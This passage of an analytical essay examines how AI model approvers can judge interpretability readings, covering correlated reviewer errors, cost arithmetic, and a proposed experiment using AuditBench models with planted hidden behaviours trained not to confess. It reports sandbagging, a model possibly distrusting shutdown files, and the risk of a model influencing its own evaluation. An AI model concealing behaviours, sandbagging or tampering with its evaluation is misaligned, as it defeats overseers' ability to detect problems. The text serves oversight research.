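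Anthropic's checks on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, show why an approver should not take "no misaligned goals" to mean "no serious problems". According to *Section 4a*, a third party's summary of the assessment, Anthropic set aside 24 hours for alignment tests before staff could use the model in agentic tools. A team that included interpretability researchers ran about 12 kinds of assessment in parallel. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and Anthropic found none later either. But the team missed the model's most concerning behaviours, which were discovered only afterwards.

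### One layer among several

People usually reply that nobody should approve a model on a clean reading alone. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Nanda's asymmetry and answers that reading internals is one layer of defence among several. Nanda agrees, and argues that a tool that misses a lot can still be useful if it catches some of what other methods miss. For example, a probe that takes little compute could check everything a model does, and a high score could trigger a slower test that takes more compute.

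How much layering methods helps depends on whether they miss the same models. If three methods each miss 30% of dangerous models, independently of one another, only 2.7% will get past all three. If every method misses the same 20% of dangerous models, adding more methods cannot bring the miss rate below 20%.

Some uses of interpretability strengthen another layer rather than add a separate one. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* describes an experiment in which subtracting the internal signal for "this is a test" from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations raised its misalignment score from 0% to 8%. The original score would have reassured an approver, and the increase is a good reason to doubt it. But 8% may not be the true rate either, because altering a model's activations may affect more than its suspicion of being tested.

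A weak layer can also do harm if people relax the others because of it. Henry notes that even a clean reading could give false reassurance, and a reader who replied to Nanda worried that people would become overconfident in interpretability and make decisions on that basis. Suppose that behavioural tests alone would catch 70% of dangerous models, and that an interpretability tool catches 20% of those the tests miss. Together they catch 76%. But if clean readings lead the testers to do less work, and the tests then catch only 60%, the two layers together catch 68%, which is less than the 70% the tests would have caught alone.

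Lindsey cites OpenAI's report that the written reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. People who approve models may therefore have to rely more on readings of internals.

### When a second reviewer helps

Requiring two people to sign off is a common safeguard. The AI Act requires this for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

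Suppose two overseers with tool A examine each model, and the employer approves it only if both are highly confident. If their mistakes are independent, both will be highly confident about 36% of the safe models (0.6²) and 4% of the dangerous ones (0.2²). In the original example, the employer would approve 54 safe models and two dangerous ones. At a cost ratio of 5, the total cost is 106, hardly better than the 110 for one overseer, because 96 safe models have to wait. At a ratio of 20, the total is 136, compared with 260 for one overseer and 150 for never approving.

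At a ratio of 5, the employer could do better by combining the two ratings than by giving each overseer a veto, but only if the approval form records the ratings as well as the signatures. If one overseer says "high" and the other "medium", the odds that the model is safe are 8 to 1, which is high enough to approve it. Approving these models as well brings the total approved to 102 safe models and eight dangerous ones, at a cost of 88.

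This assumes the overseers make their mistakes independently. The next table shows what happens if, on some share of the models, the second overseer always gives the same rating as the first, either out of deference or because the same evidence misled both. The employer again requires two "high" ratings.

| Share of models with a copied rating | Safe models approved | Dangerous models approved | Cost at ratio 5 | Cost at ratio 20 |
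|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54 | 2 | 106 | 136 |
| 10% | 58 | 3 | 106 | 148 |
| 50% | 72 | 6 | 108 | 198 |
| 100% | 90 | 10 | 110 | 260 |

At a ratio of 20, approving on two "high" ratings stops being better than refusing every model once the second overseer copies the first overseer's rating on about 11% of models. The second overseer matters most when a wrong approval would be very harmful, which is also when a little copying does the most damage. (The model counts in the second row are rounded.)

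Adding a second reviewer doesn't make tool B good enough. Two independent "high" ratings raise the odds that a model is safe to only 3.3 to 1, and at a cost ratio of 5 the total cost is 198, still worse than never approving. Raising the odds just above 5 to 1 would take "high" ratings from ten independent overseers, and all ten would give that rating to only 11% of the safe models.

Real reviewers often rely on the same evidence. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, as an extra reviewer whose view was "somewhat decoupled" from its own. Opus 4.5 could see the interpretability findings and most of the evaluation results and internal reports. Its assessment included the explanation that Opus 4.6 may have thought the files about shutdown were fake. Anthropic found the assessment largely fair, but did not consider Claude skilled enough to be an independent authority.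 The agreement is weak support for that explanation because Opus 4.5 was repeating an analysis it had been given, so any error in that analysis would affect both reviewers.

Under time pressure, Anthropic also used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it and to analyse the results. The company considered the risk small for this model but acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own evaluation this way. An error introduced at that stage would affect every reviewer who relied on the results.

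Agreement among many people has the same weakness. Anthropic used automated tests to rule out that a model could fully replace an entry-level researcher, but Opus 4.6 had passed most of them. The company therefore relied mainly on general impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could do this with current or near-future supporting software. Suppose that it could, and that each employee had a 30% chance of missing this. If their judgements were independent, the chance that all 16 missed it would be less than one in 200 million. If there was a 10% chance that they all shared a blind spot, the chance that all 16 missed it would be about 10%. Supporting software is one possible blind spot. Some of the employees thought that Opus 4.6 could already do the job with powerful enough software, and in one test an experimental setup more than doubled its score.

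A second reviewer is most useful if they work from different evidence and state their confidence before they see anyone else's. The Alignment Stress Testing team instead starts from the first teams' report. This is a good way to find flaws in an argument, but a reviewer who begins with someone else's conclusion is more likely to share its mistakes. Two people who read the same description of an activation will also see the same invented claims. The auditors in the UK exercise corrected their misjudgement of the sandbagging model Cedar with a different kind of test, not with a second look at the probe.

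Outside reviewers may share fewer of the company's assumptions, but they depend on it for access. Henry reports that Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center, called for "independent verification" that developers are managing the risks of their models. Three researchers from the evaluation organisation METR had reviewed private evidence at Anthropic, and Christiano thought it unfortunate that so much depended on them.

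## How a direct test could be built

Those calculations depend on how often an overseer rates their confidence "high" when right and when wrong. A short search found no study that computed meta-d′ or M-ratio for people using interpretability tools on a language model, though one may exist.

Several studies come close to a direct test. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) surveys work that applies both measures to the confidence of the models themselves, as Servajean and Servajean did. The professionals in *Knowing (Not) to Know* rated their own confidence, but in judgments about apartment prices and loans, not model internals.

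In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026), 295 participants judged whether each of 80 faces was real or synthetic and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each face came with a suggested answer, which the researchers attributed to an AI for some participants and to humans for the rest. Half of the suggestions were wrong. Participants agreed with 76% of the right suggestions and 43% of the wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was 66%, no better than the 67% achieved by an earlier group without advice.

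The study's signal detection analysis used d′ and the criterion c, which describe people's answers but not how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. With two possible answers and 80 trials per person, an analyst could estimate M-ratio for each group from data of this kind. This estimate could help show whether wrong suggestions make people feel sure of their mistakes, as a false description of an activation might. But the suggestions in this study only gave verdicts about photographs, and nobody had to interpret a model's internals.

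### Trials with a known answer

This proposed experiment combines published parts, and its numbers are starting points for a pilot. It uses three kinds of reading, from small to large.

| Reading | Question | How the experimenter knows the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Feature label | Does this text activate the feature? | Runs the text through the model |
| One sentence of a description | Is this sentence true? | Built the scenario from a template |
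| Hidden behaviour | Does this model have behaviour A or behaviour B? | Planted one of the two |

Each question has two possible answers, so the analyst can calculate M-ratio if there are enough trials. The feature task should supply most of the trials, because an experimenter can create thousands of questions about a real language model and check every answer exactly.

Participants would choose an answer and then, on a separate screen, give the probability that it is right, from 0% to 100%. Someone who notices a mistake after answering could give a probability below 50%. The order also resembles an audit, in which a person reaches a finding and then says how sure they are.

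Asking people for their answer and their confidence separately may make M-ratio less reliable. When Guggenmos compared published experiments, its split-half reliability averaged 0.51 where people gave the two separately and 0.83 where they gave them together, as Borowski and colleagues' participants did with one click. The experiments differed in other ways too, so the format may not explain the whole gap, but a pilot should try both formats.

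Participants would not learn the right answers until the end of the test, because overseers seldom learn them. Guggenmos also found that feedback was associated with slightly lower reliability, although that result was exploratory.

### The four arms

Each participant would work under four conditions: no tool, the real tool, a placebo tool, and the real tool with its stated confidence. The tools would have neutral names, and participants would know in advance that some might be useless. The order of the conditions and the features in each would vary from person to person.

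The arm without a tool measures what people can work out without it. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) uses the same kind of baseline for vision models. It proposes training one group to predict a model's decisions with explanations and another group without them, then dividing the first group's accuracy by the second's.

Participants without the tool still need some evidence, because M-ratio becomes meaningless when everyone is guessing. In the feature task, all participants could see a few texts that activate the feature, and the tool would add a label. In the template scenarios, the experimenter could make some details depend on others, so that a visible detail hints at a hidden one.

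A placebo tool should come from the same procedure as the real one, with only the link to the right answer removed. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows how a weaker control can mislead. The study tested whether a model's explanation of its answer drew on a hint that had influenced the answer. In one model, changing the activations along a direction that seemed to encode the hint had a larger effect than changing them along a comparable random direction. But a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of the first direction's effect.

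Random words would therefore be a poor placebo for a feature label. A better one would be a label that the same language model wrote for a different feature on a related subject, so that it isn't obviously a placebo.

The fourth arm tests whether a tool can help by showing how uncertain its readings are. According to *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, people attribute more confidence to an AI than to a human who performs equally well. If a tool doesn't display its confidence, readers may assume it is high. For feature labels, the displayed confidence could be a score for how well each label predicted activations on other texts. The experimenter should first check that this score separates good labels from bad ones.

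However, people may simply copy the tool's displayed confidence. *Beyond Awareness* (2025) describes "confidence alignment", in which a person's confidence drifts towards that of a human or AI partner. If the tool's confidence is informative, copying it would raise a person's AUROC2 without any insight of their own. To separate copying from insight, the analyst could compare only trials on which the tool displayed similar confidence and check whether the person was still more confident when right than when wrong. An employer may not mind where the insight comes from, but the source matters if the tool's confidence later becomes unreliable.

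### Why the arms need equal difficulty

AUROC2 rises with accuracy, and M-ratio corrects for this only imperfectly, so the experimenter should aim for the same accuracy in every arm. This is especially important in the fourth arm, because Li and Steyvers found that informative confidence from an AI also improved people's answers.

Guggenmos recommends a difficulty at which people answer about 80% of trials correctly. In simulations with 400 to 600 trials per person, the reliability of M-ratio was about 0.8 at that level and 0.4 at 60% correct. Rahnev sets a minimum of d′ above 1, which corresponds to about 69% correct.

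The experimenter could equalize accuracy by giving people in the weaker arms more example texts, using a pilot to find out how many they need. The questions within each arm should also be about equally hard, because a mixture of easy and hard ones inflates M-ratio. For the same reason, the experimenter should fix the difficulty before the main experiment rather than adjust it after each answer.

Matching hides the most obvious benefit of a good tool: people make fewer mistakes with it. A separate block of trials that uses the same questions and examples in every arm would measure this benefit.

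### How many trials and people

Rahnev recommends at least 100 trials per person for comparing conditions within the same people, and ideally 400 for comparing one person with another. With 50 trials, the two halves of a person's data agreed poorly, with an average correlation of 0.42 across the 17 measures. With 100 trials, the average correlation was 0.86. Guggenmos recommends a minimum of 400 trials for any study of this kind, but bases this on data that often mixed several conditions.

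Each participant would complete 100 trials in each of four arms, for a total of 400. At 45 seconds per trial, that would take five hours, which could be split into four sessions on different days. This would be enough to compare the tools but not to rank the participants, which would take about 1,600 trials each.

No published rule gives the number of people needed, but it can be roughly estimated. At 80% accuracy, someone with 100 trials makes 20 mistakes, and their AUROC2 has a standard error of about 0.055. If a tool's true effect on AUROC2 varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.05, then 24 people would usually be enough to detect an average difference of about 0.06 between two arms. At 80% accuracy, that difference roughly corresponds to a fall in M-ratio from 1 to 0.75. With ten people, the smallest detectable difference would be about 0.09. The experimenter should replace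 these figures with simulations based on the pilot.

With only 100 trials per arm, a hierarchical model like Fleming's is safer than fitting each person separately. It should cover all four arms at once and allow for correlation between each person's scores in different arms. Guggenmos warns that this structure needs care, and in 2021 knew of no version for experiments that also compare separate groups, such as experts and novices, which is a reason to keep the main comparison within people. For tasks with more than two answers, Fleming suggests AUROC2 instead.

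It would be a mistake here to follow the common practice of excluding people who give the same confidence rating on most trials. Rahnev excluded those who did so on more than 85% of trials, because their scores can be unstable. In a test of overseers, that rule would remove anyone like Anna, who was 70% sure of everything. The analyst should report how many such people there are in each arm, since a tool that makes people equally sure of every reading has failed to help them tell which readings are wrong.

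### Inflated confidence or real insight

Here are some made-up averages for arms in which everyone is right 80% of the time. The last two rows are alternative results for the same tool.

| Arm | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 78% | 72% | 77% |
| Placebo tool | 86% | 80% | 85% |
| Real tool, if it inflates confidence | 88% | 82% | 87% |
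| Real tool, if it gives insight | 82% | 62% | 78% |

If the tool only inflates confidence, people become surer of their right and wrong answers alike, so average confidence rises while accuracy stays the same and M-ratio does not improve. The placebo also produces most of this rise, which suggests that having any label to read makes people feel better informed.

If the tool gives real insight, M-ratio is higher than with either no tool or the placebo. Average confidence doesn't need to change much. In the table it rises by one point, because people become slightly surer when right and much less sure when wrong. People would probably rate the inflating tool higher in a questionnaire at the end of the session.

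A tool might raise both average confidence and M-ratio. The analyst should then check the result with meta-noise as well, and an employer could keep the gain in insight while correcting for the inflated confidence. If M-ratio rose just as much with the placebo, the label's content would not be the cause. Perhaps reading any label makes people examine the texts more carefully. If M-ratio fell while confidence rose, the tool would be making people surer of the wrong readings in particular.

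### Where the answers come from

The best source of hidden behaviours is AuditBench, a collection of models by Sheshadri and colleagues. It is useful for this experiment mainly because they varied the training. They planted each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, by training it either on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

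How the behaviour was planted made a large difference to the AI investigator's success. Without special tools, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts, and this rose to 58.0% with a tool that made the model complete many different texts. This tool did not use the model's internals, and most of its advantage came from models trained on documents, where it reached 86.6% with the weaker training against confession. Tools that used the internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for that same group of models, but made almost no difference for those trained on conversations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit for either group. An experiment that used only document-trained models could therefore make a tool look much better than it is.

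AuditBench also can't provide hundreds of independent trials, because it has only 14 behaviours and participants would soon learn the list. Some models flatter people or promote themselves in ordinary conversation, so participants may recognize the behaviour without the tool. The experimenter would also have to add models without a hidden behaviour, given similar training on harmless conversations.

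Dingeto's artificial scenarios give exact answers for individual sentences. A program fills the gaps in a fixed story or marketplace template, so the experimenter knows every detail and where it appears. The activation can contain different details depending on where the researcher reads it, because by that point the model may have kept a detail, partly lost it, or not reached it yet.

The describers stated all three kinds of detail with the same confidence. They were right about fully available details in 44% to 96% of cases, depending on the training run, and about partly available ones in 15% to 26%. For details that the model had not reached, they did no better than chance. A participant who noticed that one kind of detail was usually right could score well from that pattern alone, so each kind should have about as many true sentences as false ones. A describer can also guess correctly,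 which makes a sentence true of the scenario even if the activation doesn't contain that information, so the experimenter has to choose which of the two to ask participants about. The models are also very small, so success with them may not carry over to larger ones.

A third possibility is to ask about circuits, the sets of components and connections that carry out a particular computation. InterpBench is a set of partly artificial models whose circuits are known because of how the models were built. For ordinary language models, researchers usually score a proposed circuit by replacing the signals outside it and checking how much the model's output changes. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found that this score is unreliable as an answer key. They compared pairs of same-sized circuits that four automated methods had found in ordinary language models.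 In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, the circuit with the better score was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts.

Suppose a participant identifies the better circuit every time, but the answer key is wrong for 20% of pairs. They would be scored as right only 80% of the time. If the errors in the key were unrelated to their confidence, their AUROC2 would be 0.5, as though they had no insight into their own accuracy. Circuit questions should therefore use models with known circuits. These questions also suit specialists better than overseers in general.

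Expert opinion can't replace an answer key either. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the first two conflicting accounts of the algebra networks had both passed peer review.

### Objections to the design

The most serious problem with AuditBench is that its planted behaviours may be unlike natural ones. Varying the training reduces this problem but does not remove it. If planted behaviours leave more conspicuous traces, then failure to recognize mistaken readings of them would be a bad sign for natural behaviours, while success would be only weakly encouraging. The experimenter could at least check whether people can still tell when their readings are wrong after the method of planting changes. Someone who learned when to be confident on document-trained models might become confident for the wrong reasons on conversation-trained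 ones. If this ability does not carry over between two artificial methods, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to natural behaviours.

The feature task avoids the problem because nobody plants the features. Some natural behaviours also have causes that experimenters can check, such as the random-number function that Gemma-3-27B described correctly once the function's parameters were renamed. Participants could predict the effect of an edit like this renaming, state their confidence, and later find out whether they were right. But none of this tests a model that hides its motives without being trained to.

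Experts are scarce, and it isn't obvious that other participants can substitute for them. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), people with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately. That study used logic problems, so it doesn't show that interpretability experts are poor judges of their own accuracy, but it is a good reason not to assume they are good ones. It would be sensible to run the full experiment first with people who have some machine learning training, discard the tools that do no better than the placebo, and then test the rest with experts. Ten experts with 100 trials per arm could reveal a large effect but couldn't rule out a modest one.

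Another difficulty is that real audits produce only a few large verdicts, but auditors make many small readings on the way to a verdict and could write down a credence for each reading. Large verdicts can also be collected fairly quickly. The auditor in Treutlein and colleagues' exercise judged five models in two hours. At that pace, one person could judge all 56 AuditBench models in about 22 hours. Those 56 verdicts would be enough for a rough AUROC2, although subtler behaviours would probably take longer to judge and the repeated behaviours would make the verdicts less independent.

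Even then, people who know which of their small readings are wrong may not know when their overall verdict is wrong. The auditing benchmark gives some reason to worry about this, because accurate evidence from a tool often did not improve the AI investigator's conclusion. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, 246 people used AI on 20 law school admission problems. They scored three points above the norm but overestimated their scores by four points. They could have had good insight into individual answers and still misjudged the total. Servajean and Servajean argue that if language models' metacognitive efficiency depends strongly on the task, results from one task are weak evidence about others. Among the studies of people that Fleming cites, some found a modest correlation between metacognitive efficiency in perception and in memory, and others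 found none.

The experiment could test this directly by having the same people do both the small readings and the verdicts. An extension of Fleming's method estimates the correlation between people's M-ratios in two tasks. In a simulation with 100 people and a true correlation of 0.6, the method's interval contained the true value. But 100 overseers would be hard to find, and 56 verdicts from one person are barely enough data to contribute to the estimate. A first experiment could probably show whether a tool helps people know when to doubt their small readings, but showing whether those people also know when to doubt their verdicts would take a much larger one.
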